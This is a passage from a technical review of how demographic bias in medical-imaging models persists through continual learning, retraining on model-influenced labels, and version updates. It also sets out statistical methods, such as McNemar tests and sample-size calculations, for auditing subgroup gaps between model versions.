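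Similar patterns appeared in satellite images of two types of site in America and Asia. The first task used images from 2010, and the second used images from 2016 and 2017. This change over time is more natural than turning photographs gray, but the test is still very different from one on medical images.

### A controlled test on medical images

Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2025), in *BiasPruner*, ran a similar experiment on two collections of skin images and one of chest X-rays. They report detailed figures for skin photographs, with skin tone as the source of bias. Each of the two tasks had its own two diagnoses. A balanced task had 200 images for each combination of diagnosis and skin tone (light or dark). To create a biased task, the team removed images of one diagnosis on light skin and of the other on dark skin, so that skin tone helped predict the diagnosis. All test sets were unbiased.

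They then fine-tuned models on a balanced second task and compared the results after a balanced and a biased first task:

| Measure on the second task | Balanced first task | Biased first task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 72.1% | 56.6% |
| Difference in accuracy between light and dark skin | 0.13 | 0.25 |

This is the most direct medical evidence that skew in early data can persist after an update, but the biased first task also had fewer images. Halving two of the four combinations left 600 instead of 800, and a model that learned less from its first task may also do worse on its second. A balanced first task with 600 images would have separated the effect of the skew from the effect of having fewer images.

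Comparing two versions of EWC avoids this problem because both started from the same biased task. The accuracy gap between skin tones was 0.11 larger in the version with the stronger penalty. A strong penalty may also make the new diagnoses harder to learn, which could explain some of the increase, but the result agrees with Lee and colleagues' findings.

The team also found backward transfer. When the second task was biased, accuracy on the balanced first task was 20.6 points lower with a weak EWC penalty and 12.7 points lower with a strong one. Trends were similar for age in the other skin collection and for sex in the NIH chest X-rays.

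Each task had different diagnoses, so the experiment is more like adding new diseases to a model than updating one for a new scanner or hospital. It does not show how much bias carries over when the disease stays the same.

### Adding new diseases to a chest X-ray model

Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Evolution in Continual Learning for Medical Imaging*, tracked subgroup gaps across five tasks, each of which added two or three diseases. They used Stanford's CheXpert collection (12 diseases) and the NIH collection (14 diseases) separately. They included one X-ray per patient and left out those labeled "no finding".

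They measured AUC and gaps in sensitivity after the last task, averaged over all the diseases. A positive sex gap means sensitivity was higher in men, and a positive age gap means it was higher in patients under 20 than in those over 60. Joint training, in which the model learns all the diseases at once, provides a comparison without forgetting.

| Method | AUC, CheXpert | AUC, NIH | Sex gap, CheXpert | Sex gap, NIH | Age gap, CheXpert | Age gap, NIH |
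|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Joint training | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.008 | −0.010 | 0.148 | −0.024 |
| Pseudo-labels | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.061 | 0.043 |
| Learning without forgetting | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.046 |
| Learning without forgetting plus replay | 0.67 | 0.65 | −0.002 | −0.021 | 0.023 | −0.002 |
| Replay | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.013 | −0.022 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.014 | −0.115 |

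On CheXpert, learning without forgetting had a larger sex gap than joint training (0.028 against 0.008) but a smaller age gap (0.059 against 0.148). The smaller age gap may not be an improvement, because AUC was also much lower (0.68 against 0.78), and a model that guesses at random has the same sensitivity in every group. Fine-tuning was close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.55, and both of its gaps were small. Ceccon and colleagues therefore did not interpret the gaps of the fine-tuned and replay models.

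Replay did badly because each task had labels only for its own diseases, although an X-ray can show several. The same or a similar image could therefore appear in two tasks with different labels, so the labels on stored examples conflicted with those on new ones. A hospital that labels every disease in every update would not have this problem, so the result is not evidence against replay in general.

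The team recommends pseudo-labels, which had the highest AUC of the sequential methods and almost no sex gap. The evidence for the small sex gap is weak. The gap moved up and down between tasks, so its final value of 0.001 on CheXpert may partly reflect when the sequence stopped. The gaps are also averages over diseases, so gaps in opposite directions could cancel out.

Ceccon and colleagues trained their models on different diseases in turn, but they did not vary the demographic skew of the first dataset, for example by starting a second set of models from balanced data. Their results therefore cannot show how much of any gap was inherited. The larger sex gap after learning without forgetting could have come from the old model's scores, the new images or the method's lower accuracy. The study does show that the choice of method can change the size of a gap and even which group it disadvantages.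 In the NIH data, for example, sensitivity was slightly higher for women after joint training but slightly higher for men after learning without forgetting.

### Keeping all the old data

In *Where is the Truth?*, Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024) found that keeping every old image can fail to prevent these problems if training also starts from the old weights. They generated pictures of simple objects and trained networks to recognize those that contained both a sphere and a small cube. Each of three tasks had its own shortcut. In the first, every positive picture contained a blue object and no negative picture did. The second and third tasks used metal objects and large objects in the same way.

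In one version of the experiment, a shortcut from one task could appear in any picture in the other tasks, where it was often misleading. Only the true rule worked reliably in all three tasks. The team tested an ordinary image network and a network that first identified the properties of each object. The test pictures had no planted shortcuts, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training method | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, object-based network |
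|---|---:|---:|
| All three tasks together | 95.7% | 70.8% |
| One task at a time, keeping all earlier images | 72.6% | 69.9% |
| Replay with 100 stored images | 51.0% | 61.2% |
| EWC | 50.0% | 50.1% |

In the first two rows, the ordinary network had the same data available by the end of training, but its accuracy was 23 points lower when it learned the tasks in sequence. Presumably it had learned the first shortcut before seeing any pictures that contradicted it, and later training did not fully undo this. This suggests that retraining from scratch on pooled data can remove a bias that would remain if training continued on the same data. But learning the tasks in sequence made hardly any difference to the object-based network, so the effect depends on the type of model.

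In another version, each shortcut appeared only in the positive pictures of its own task. Even training on all the tasks together then gave only 50% accuracy on the test pictures. A network could classify every training picture correctly by looking for anything blue, metal or large, without learning the true rule. The medical equivalent would be several hospitals that each leave a different mark on their scans of sick patients and on no other scans. Pooling their data would not teach a model to ignore the marks.

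These pictures are an extreme case, because the shortcut always gave the right answer within each task. Lee and colleagues found a related problem with real faces. In their first task, most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. The second task reversed this pattern, so gender did not predict age in the two sets combined. They trained a model on the first set and then on both sets together, replaying all the old images.

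The result depended on whether the two sets looked alike in other ways. When they did, the average gap in accuracy between men and women was about 3 percentage points. When people in one set had their mouths slightly open and people in the other did not, the gap was 63 points on the first task and 44 on the second. The model had apparently learned a separate shortcut for each set. It recognized 96% of young women but 31% of young men in the first task, and 37% of young women but 88% of young men in the second.

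The same could happen when a model learns from two hospitals with opposite demographic skews. The combined data might look balanced, but if the hospitals use different scanners, the model could tell their images apart and learn a different shortcut for each hospital. Developers would therefore need to check the balance within each hospital's data as well as in the combined data.

### Balanced memory

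Lee and colleagues propose storing equal numbers of images for each combination of task, category and group. After the last task, developers retrain only the network's last layer on this balanced store. Developers can add this step to any of the other methods. In a sequence of ten tasks with ten categories each, a store of 2,000 images was enough for 10 per combination.

The table shows results with 2,000 stored images for the photographs and 320 for faces. For the photographs, bias is the share of correct answers that became wrong when the team switched between color and gray. For faces, it is the average difference in accuracy between men and women in recognizing blond hair.

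| Images and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Photographs, learning without forgetting | 67.8% | 70.8% | 28.3% | 18.0% |
| Photographs, EWC | 41.1% | 49.8% | 46.2% | 31.9% |
| Faces, learning without forgetting | 95.5% | 94.2% | 29.4% | 23.1% |
| Faces, EWC | 95.0% | 89.7% | 28.4% | 16.7% |

On the photographs, the balanced store raised accuracy and reduced bias with these two methods. On the faces, the largest reduction in bias came with a loss of more than 5 points in accuracy. Adding the balanced store to ordinary replay reduced bias on the faces only from 27.3% to 24.8%, and adding it to one newer replay method increased bias slightly.

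Much of the bias remained in every case. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the features may still be biased, since only the last layer changes. This fits the fine-tuning evidence, where shortcuts survived in frozen features even when the new images contained many exceptions to them.

The method also requires a group label for every stored image and enough patients in every combination of disease and group. A chest X-ray model for 14 diseases, two sexes and four age bands would need diseased patients in 112 combinations, some of which may be very rare. Some datasets may contain no images where the shortcut fails. In Busch and colleagues' pictures, where the shortcut was always right within a task, the balanced store left the ordinary network's accuracy at 49.5%, no better than guessing. A company that must delete its old patient images cannot use any method that stores them.

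### Removing biased parts of the network

BiasPruner needs neither old images nor group labels. Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024) introduced it in a shorter paper, also titled *BiasPruner*, and the 2025 article compares it with more methods. For each task, it goes through four steps:

1. Train a network to rely on shortcuts. The training error is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and q is 0.7. Compared with ordinary training, this multiplies each image's influence by p^q, or about 0.93 for an image with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with p = 0.1. The network therefore concentrates on easy images, which are more likely to fit a shortcut.
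2. Score each unit, meaning a feature detector in the network. The score is high if the unit's response varies more across easy images than across images that the network confidently gets wrong.
3. Remove the 60% of units with the highest scores.
4. Fine-tune the remaining subnetwork with extra weight on hard images, then freeze it. Later tasks can use its features but cannot change them.

The team tested the method on two collections of skin images and on NIH chest X-rays, using all the diagnoses. They looked for bias by skin tone in one skin collection, by age in the other and by sex in the X-rays. The table gives overall accuracy, followed by the difference in sensitivity between groups. The third row combines PackNet with a standard remedy that reweights the training images to offset imbalances between groups.

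| Method | Skin images, by tone | Skin images, by age | Chest X-rays, by sex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EWC | 0.324; 0.342 | 0.772; 0.360 | 0.417; 0.264 |
| PackNet | 0.414; 0.425 | 0.808; 0.302 | 0.458; 0.284 |
| PackNet with reweighting | 0.472; 0.246 | 0.842; 0.189 | 0.459; 0.192 |
| BiasPruner | 0.512; 0.202 | 0.858; 0.127 | 0.507; 0.188 |

BiasPruner was more accurate than EWC and PackNet and had smaller gaps in sensitivity on all three collections. For the darkest skin type, its accuracy was 0.584, compared with 0.319 for PackNet and 0.244 for EWC. It had a smaller advantage over methods that also corrected for imbalance. On chest X-rays, another frozen-subnetwork method with reweighting had a gap of 0.184, slightly smaller than BiasPruner's. Unlike BiasPruner, however, reweighting needs group labels.

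On the chest X-rays, whether BiasPruner or EWC was fairer depended on the measure. BiasPruner had a smaller gap in sensitivity than EWC but a wider gap in accuracy. Its accuracy was 0.525 in men and 0.484 in women, a gap of 0.041, while EWC's was 0.428 in men and 0.405 in women, a gap of 0.023. BiasPruner was still more accurate for both sexes.

The studies also report a "demographic parity ratio", which was 0.821 for BiasPruner and 0.562 for EWC on chest X-rays. The name is misleading because the 2025 article calculates the ratio separately for patients with the same true diagnosis. This makes it closer to a comparison of sensitivity or false positive rates than to demographic parity. A high value therefore does not mean the model flagged equal shares of men and women. The formula also compares only two groups, and the article does not explain how the team applied it to six skin types.

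Pruning the biased units may contribute little to the method's benefit. When the team removed units at random and kept the other steps, accuracy on the skin-tone collection fell only from 0.512 to 0.508, and the parity ratio from 0.331 to 0.328. Results on the other two collections were also close. Removing the extra weight on hard images had a larger effect, reducing accuracy to 0.481 and the ratio to 0.247. Most of the benefit may therefore come from giving hard images more weight during fine-tuning.

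BiasPruner later gives hard images more weight, which could cause trouble if the labels are unreliable. Researchers originally designed the training error in its first step to cope with wrong labels, on the assumption that many hard images are mislabeled. In the NIH collection, which has noisy labels, some of the hard images will be mislabeled, and the model may learn from those errors.

BiasPruner also takes longer to run as the number of tasks grows, because it runs every subnetwork on each batch of images and selects the one with the strongest response. Bayasi and colleagues did not include BiasPruner in their controlled experiment with balanced and biased first tasks. The method clearly reduced some gaps, but no one has measured how much inherited bias it removes.

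## How a deployed model shapes its next training data

A new model trained from scratch can still learn an old model's errors from its training data, even though it shares none of the old weights. Once a hospital uses a model, the model's output affects what doctors write in their reports, which patients have further tests and which images the hospital keeps. These records may then be used to train the next model. If skew in the first training set caused a gap between patient groups, and the new model learns that gap from the records, it is still inherited bias.

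A deployed model can shape its next training data in four main ways. Doctors may follow the model's report and record it as the diagnosis. Patients whom the model does not flag may never have the tests that would reveal its errors. Software may reject poor images, which then never enter the dataset. Clinics may stop using a model that works badly for their patients, and their data then stop arriving. Researchers have observed the first and third of these in reading experiments and in clinics. The evidence for the other two is more indirect, and researchers have mostly used simulations to study the effects of retraining on the affected data.

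### Doctors who follow the model's advice

Many imaging labels come from radiologists' reports. If the radiologist saw the model's answer before writing the report, the label may partly repeat that answer. The label then resembles a pseudo-label, but it comes from a report signed by a doctor, and a developer who later finds it in the archive cannot tell it from an independent reading.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study that measured this effect. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammogram cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. But in the 14 cases where it wrongly marked something suspicious, they cleared more patients with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). If readers in clinics behave similarly,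 missed cancers will enter the records as healthy more often than false alarms will enter as cancer. However, the tool was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a clinic would tolerate.

In other experiments, readers followed false alarms too, especially if they were inexperienced. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested scores on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Inexperienced readers chose the right score for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, cautions against applying these numbers directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and 12 of its last 40 suggestions were wrong.

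In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), inexperienced readers rated brain scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers rated them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings in both cases. The effect was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), where wrong advice reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students. How many of a model's errors end up in the labels will therefore depend on who reads the scans.

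Some screening programs may store the model's output without involving a human reader. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) covers 45 sites that used software to detect diabetic eye disease, where human graders checked photographs from 4,537 patients. The software put 7.2% of the patients it could grade in the two most severe stages, while the human graders put 3.7% of theirs there. A program that saved the software's grades as labels would have recorded almost twice as much severe disease as one that saved the human grades.

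### Missed disease stored as healthy

Patients the model flags usually have another scan or a biopsy, which corrects the record if the model was wrong, but patients it doesn't flag often have neither. Because of this selective verification, a model that misses a larger share of cases in one group can make the disease appear less common in that group in the next training data, even if it is equally common in both groups.

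Suppose a model reads scans from two groups, A and B, of 1,000 patients each, and 100 patients in each group have the disease. The model's sensitivity is 0.90 in group A and 0.72 in group B. Doctors find half of the missed cases later, when symptoms appear, and the hospital labels the other half healthy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the model | 90 | 72 |
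| Missed by the model but found later | 5 | 14 |
| Never found and labeled healthy | 5 | 14 |
| Prevalence in the next dataset | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Sensitivity calculated from those labels | 95% | 84% |

The true prevalence is 10% in both groups. The example assumes that follow-up tests correct every false alarm, so no healthy patient receives a disease label. If doctors instead recorded one in ten false alarms as disease, and the false positive rates were 23% in A and 8% in B, the recorded prevalence would be 11.6% in A and 9.3% in B.

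A new model would learn a slightly lower starting probability for group B. The difference between 9.5% and 8.6% shifts the log-odds by only 0.11, compared with 1.35 in the earlier example of two groups and one threshold. The greater danger is that the false labels all belong to patients whose disease the first model missed, so the new model learns that these patients' signs of disease are normal. Group B has 14 such labels and group A has 5.

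The false labels also make the gap in sensitivity look smaller than it is. The real gap is 18 percentage points, but a hospital that calculates it from its own records will get 11, because the cases nobody found don't count as misses.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI advice can change who gets follow-up tests. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested residents, doctors still in specialist training, on simulated breast-imaging cases. When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents who had chosen the correct BI-RADS category still changed the patient's management to match the AI in 19.4% of cases, so a correct reading does not guarantee the right next test. The study did not follow real patients or train a model on the resulting labels.

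### Images that never enter the dataset

Quality checks can remove a patient's images before anyone labels them. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The developers had trained the model on high-quality photographs and set it to reject images below a certain standard. Nurses often worked in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review). Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day.

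The Thai study examined the clinics' work, not later training data. But if developers trained the next version only on accepted photographs, its training set would again contain few images taken in dim rooms, repeating the first set's skew in image quality.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compares two programs, IDx-DR and RetCAD, using photographs from a screening service that already relied on IDx-DR. The researchers could obtain images only from the 779 patients who had passed IDx-DR's quality check, and RetCAD then rejected another 21. They used the images for testing, but a model trained on the same archive would also lack the patients who failed IDx-DR's check.

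Image-quality software can reject images from some groups more often than others. *Retinograd-AI* (2025) assessed the quality of retinal images from patients with inherited eye diseases. The software accepted 80.2% of images from White patients and 67.7% from Asian and mixed patients, so a hospital that kept only accepted images would lose a larger share of those from Asian and mixed patients. It accepted 39.0% of images from children under 15, compared with 82.5% from patients aged 30 to 50.

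A patient's disease can also lead the model to reject an image. Retinograd-AI accepted 93.1% of images from patients with disease-causing variants in the *PRPH2* gene, but 27.1% from those with variants in *RDH12*. Part of the difference between ethnic groups may therefore come from which diseases their patients had. A dataset restricted to accepted images would contain very few examples of some conditions.

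Many of the rejected images are usable. In the Indian study, the software called 20.9% of patients' photographs ungradable for diabetic eye disease, while the human graders called 13.1% ungradable. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a study with a larger difference, 36% for the software and 16% for an ophthalmologist. A looser check removes fewer patients, but storing the software's answers for eyes that human graders cannot assess would add unreliable labels. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), the software accepted 99.5% of images and the human graders accepted 92.7%. Of the 50 eyes that the graders could not assess, 21 had cataracts.

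### Clinics that stop using the model

A maker that collects data from its customers loses a source when a customer leaves, and clinics where the model performs badly have the most reason to leave. Drukker and colleagues use the term "activity bias" for a related problem, training on data from the sites most active in imaging, archiving and developing models.

Suppose ten hospitals use a model, send its maker equal numbers of scans, and have equal numbers of diseased patients. At eight of them, 10% of patients are over 80 and the model's sensitivity is 90%. At the other two, 40% are over 80 and sensitivity is 70%. If those two hospitals stop using the model and sending scans, the share of patients over 80 in the maker's new data falls from 16% to 10%. Overall sensitivity rises from 86% to 90%, although the model has not changed.

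Evidence for this route is thin. Davis and colleagues' 2022 review reports that declining local performance has forced health systems to deactivate commercial AI tools, but it does not trace the effect on the makers' later data. *Barriers and Enablers* describes an Australian study in which a model trained on retinal images from a Chinese population gave more false alarms for Aboriginal patients than for others. Clinics serving mainly Aboriginal patients would have had good reason to abandon such a model, but that does not show that any did.

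### Simulations of repeated retraining

In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* noted that nobody had yet observed a feedback loop of this kind in healthcare. Since then, no published study appears to have followed one from start to finish in medical imaging. The best evidence on retraining comes from simulations based on hospital records.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used records of about 31,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital to train models that predicted which patients would die. In their simulation, when a model wrongly predicted a death, doctors gave the patient only palliative care and the patient died. The recorded death then matched the model's prediction, and the team used it as a label in the next update.

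When doctors always trusted the model, its false positive rate rose from 20% with repeated updates. After each update, the team reset the threshold to bring the rate back to 20% on the recorded data. But false alarms that had led to patients' deaths were now counted as correct predictions, so each reset allowed new false alarms. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, so its AUC stayed about the same and did not reveal the increase. The false positive rate rose more slowly when doctors sometimes overruled the model.

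Some of those updates continued from the old weights. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), from the same group, is a better test of whether discarding the weights solves the problem. The team fitted every new model from scratch, and performance still deteriorated. At an initial false positive rate of 20%, large networks declined much faster than logistic regression because they could fit the false labels more closely. At an initial rate of 10%, model size made no clear difference.

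In the 2022 study, frequent updates did no more damage than occasional ones when the team kept all the earlier data, but they did more when the team discarded older data, because false labels then made up a larger share of the remaining data. Keeping the first training set can therefore protect a model from its own later errors, but it also preserves any skew in that set.

Most results from these simulations assume the worst case, in which doctors act on every false alarm and every such action changes the outcome. The simulations did not compare patient groups. Only false alarms could corrupt the labels, although Adam and colleagues say the same results would hold if missed cases did so instead. Missed cases are the more likely problem in imaging.

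ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarizes another simulation, in which a model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. One model could also degrade the data for another. A model predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after the hospital had used a separate model for kidney injury. So a hospital that buys an imaging model from a new maker may still train it on labels that the previous maker's model influenced.

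Estimates of performance loss based on a working tool are smaller. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which warns staff at a Toronto hospital when a patient on a ward may deteriorate. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the findings to simulate retraining. Each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated over repeated retraining.

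The main problem for CHARTwatch is that a correct warning can prevent the outcome it predicts, so the patient looks like a false alarm in the records. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this effect mathematically. The effect matters less for a model that detects disease already visible on a scan, because later treatment does not change what the scan showed, but it would matter for a model that predicts who will develop cancer within five years.

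### Collecting labels that do not depend on the model

A biopsy result or a later outcome is a safer label than a report written with the model's answer on the screen. But outcomes take time. Three years of follow-up imaging confirmed one of the normal cases in the mammography study, and a maker that waited that long for labels would always be training on scans at least three years old. Biopsies alone are not enough, because doctors rarely biopsy a patient unless they or the model found something suspicious.

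Hospitals can fill this gap by checking a random sample of unflagged patients. In the worked example, if the false positive rate in group B is 8%, the model leaves 856 of the 1,000 patients unflagged, 28 of them diseased. A thorough check of a random tenth would find about three of the 28, and developers could give each sampled patient ten times the usual weight in training. With numbers this small, chance could easily make the estimate 10 or 50 instead of 28, so the hospital would need to combine several years of data or check a larger share of group B. For people who are probably healthy, a second reading or another scan is more realistic than a biopsy.

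Deleting suspect labels takes less work, but it suits a model that raises false alarms better than one that misses disease. In Adam and colleagues' intensive-care simulations, the best remedy they tried was to leave out every new patient the model had flagged. The equivalent for missed disease would be to leave out everyone the model had called healthy, which is most of the dataset. Automatic methods for finding the false labels did poorly, and on a set of credit records, none of those tested beat chance.

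Hospitals should also record whether the reader saw the AI's output before writing the report. Developers could then train and test on independent readings, or at least compare them with the rest. Adam and colleagues recommend recording the clinician's opinion both before and immediately after the prediction, for a random fraction of patients to avoid disrupting work. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) suggests that radiologists read the scan unaided first and document their impression. Most proposed remedies depend on knowing when a prediction influenced a decision, according to the simulation study in ACP Internist.

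A sudden improvement in a model's recorded performance can be a warning sign. Adam and colleagues propose testing whether apparent sensitivity rises after deployment. In group B of the worked example, it would rise from 72% to 84% with no change in the model, assuming the earlier labels were complete. A real improvement or a run of easier cases could produce the same rise, so the test can give reason to investigate but cannot identify the cause.

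None of these measures recovers images that the software rejected. Hospitals would have to keep those images, record why they were rejected and ask a specialist to grade the readable ones. In Thailand, Google's team changed its protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The change was meant to spare patients unnecessary referrals, but the same review could supply labels for the next training set. To get data from clinics that drop a model, its maker would need them to agree beforehand to provide a final sample of their scans and diagnoses.

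## Comparing patient groups from one version to the next

A developer or hospital can find out whether a gap between patient groups persists, grows or shrinks by running every version of the model on the same patients and comparing the results group by group. However, most test sets contain too few diseased patients from small groups to give a clear answer. Finding out where a gap came from takes a different kind of experiment.

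### Groups, test sets and thresholds

Auditors should choose the groups before they see any results, or they may report only the groups in which the new version does well. They usually choose age, sex and race. They should also include scanner make, X-ray view and image quality, because each can cause a gap or be mistaken for a patient trait. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a program that looks for tuberculosis (TB) on chest X-rays, using 6,524 people from South Africa and Lesotho. One type of X-ray machine was used for all 542 South African participants and for nobody in Lesotho, so a difference between that machine and the others could equally be a difference between the countries.

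Combinations of groups matter as well, but two sexes, four age bands, four racial groups and three scanner makes already give 96 combinations. If auditors tested each one at the usual 5% level and no real differences existed, about five would still appear to differ by chance. A sensible approach is to choose a few main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as leads to follow up. In Nzimande's study, an apparent difference between two machines was no longer significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons.

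The audit needs two test sets. A locked set, which developers never use for training, keeps the patients constant so that only the model changes. A recent set shows how each version performs on current patients and scanners. Running both versions on both sets separates the effect of the update from the effect of changing patients, as in this invented example of a gap in sensitivity:

| | Locked test set | Recent test set |
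|---|---:|---:|
| Old version | 20 points | 26 points |
| New version | 12 points | 18 points |

The update reduced the gap by 8 points in both sets of patients, while the change in patients increased it by 6. A hospital that compared only the old version's result on the original patients (20) with the new version's result on recent patients (18) would conclude that the update had made almost no difference.

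For each group, auditors should report sensitivity and false positive rate at the threshold the clinic uses, along with AUC and calibration, all with uncertainty intervals. An update can change what a score means. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of another TB program on 2,708 X-rays from Ho Chi Minh City. At a threshold of 0.217, the old version had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 46%, while the new version had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 23%, which would have sent 36% more people for laboratory tests. Raising the new version's threshold to 0.480 brought its sensitivity back to 90% and its specificity to 43%.

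Patient groups with the same AUC can also differ in sensitivity at a given threshold. In Nzimande's study, the newer CAD4TB version had an AUC of 0.86 in both men and women, but the threshold that gave 90% sensitivity was 29 in men and 7 in women. At the threshold of about 21 that gave 90% sensitivity overall, the program would therefore have missed a larger share of TB cases in women than in men.

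A new version of a model may find more disease by flagging almost every patient. *Towards Automated Spine Fracture Detection on Whole-Body CT of Polytraumatized Patients* compares two versions of a fracture detector on 100 scans. Sensitivity rose from 0.87 to 0.97, but the number of scans flagged also rose, from 76 to 98, and the number with at least three false findings rose from 35 to 96. If an update did this in only one patient group, comparing sensitivity alone would make the new version appear to serve that group well.

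### How many patients an audit needs

The uncertainty in a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of diseased patients, not the total number of scans. For a sensitivity of *p* measured in *n* diseased patients, the approximate 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 50 diseased patients, a measured sensitivity of 0.80 has a margin of error of 0.11, so the true value could plausibly be from 0.69 to 0.91. At 5% prevalence, finding those 50 patients takes 1,000 scans. The other 950 scans are of healthy patients, enough to measure a false positive rate of 0.10 to within about 2 percentage points. An audit will therefore usually detect a difference in false alarms long before it detects a difference in missed disease.

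Comparing two groups is harder because both estimates are uncertain. Suppose the true sensitivities are 0.80 and 0.85, and the auditors want an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level. The number of diseased patients needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

At 5% prevalence, that is 18,000 images per group, assuming one per patient. A large screening program might have that many each for men and women, but few hospitals will have that many for a minority group, let alone for people over 80 within it.

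The approximate formula fails for very small groups. If a model finds all three diseased patients in a group, the formula gives 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval, a better method, runs from 44% to 100%. Codlin's smallest combination, women under 55 with previous TB, had 54 people, three of whom tested positive. The AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.81 between versions, but the interval for the newer version ran from 0.51, which is close to guessing, to 1.00, a perfect ranking.

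Auditors can reduce the work by collecting diseased patients from several years and adding only a sample of healthy ones. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) did this with 4,308 patients who had TB and 8,582 who did not. This gives valid estimates of sensitivity and the false positive rate if the sampling within each category is fair. Auditors cannot use such a set to measure calibration without a correction, because the sampling raises the share of patients with the disease, here to a third. Small hospitals could also pool their results, which Davis and colleagues suggest doing through existing networks for exchanging health records.

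### Comparing versions on the same patients

Two versions can have the same sensitivity and still miss different people. Suppose each finds 40 of the same 50 cancers:

| | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old version finds it | 34 | 6 |
| Old version misses it | 6 | 4 |

Both versions have a sensitivity of 80%, but they disagree on 12 patients. The new version detects disease in six patients the old one missed, and misses it in six the old one detected. If the six newly missed patients were all over 80 years old, the update would have created a new gap between age groups without changing overall sensitivity.

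The McNemar test uses only the patients on whom the versions disagree. If neither version is better, each disagreement is as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. A split of six and six is therefore no evidence of a difference. If the new version had gained ten cancers and lost two, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. For larger numbers, the usual statistic is:

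(gained − lost)² / (gained + lost)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Testing both versions on the same patients also reduces the number of patients an audit needs, especially when the versions usually agree. To detect an improvement from 0.80 to 0.85 with separate patients for each version, auditors would need about 900 diseased patients per version. If they test both versions on the same patients, they need about 750 in total when the versions disagree on 24% of patients, and about 280 when they disagree on only 9%. Comparisons between patient groups don't get this reduction, because no patient can be in both groups.

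*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Transpara, a commercial breast-screening program, on 117,709 examinations from Norway. The program scores each examination from 1 to 10. In the table, cancers with a score of 10 count as flagged, and interval cancers are those diagnosed within two years of a screening that found no cancer.

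| | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 737 | 200 |
| Flagged by old version | 642 | 90 |
| Flagged by new version | 689 | 89 |
| Gained | 58 | 23 |
| Lost | 11 | 24 |
| Flagged by neither | 37 | 87 |

For cancers found at screening, the McNemar statistic is 32, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance. For interval cancers, it is 0.02. The two versions flagged almost the same number of these cancers (90 and 89), but 47 of the 200 women would have received a different result. The AUC for all cancers combined rose from 0.908 to 0.928, even though the new version flagged no more of the interval cancers.

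The last row also shows that the new version failed to flag 87 (79%) of the 110 interval cancers that the old version did not flag. If the two versions' misses were unrelated, we would expect about 61 repeats. The excess does not prove that the new version inherited a fault, because some cancers are hard for any model to detect. Larsen and colleagues cite earlier research in which screening could have found only 20% to 30% of interval cancers sooner. Repeated misses are more worrying when they are common in one patient group and human readers can see the disease.

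### Testing whether a gap has changed

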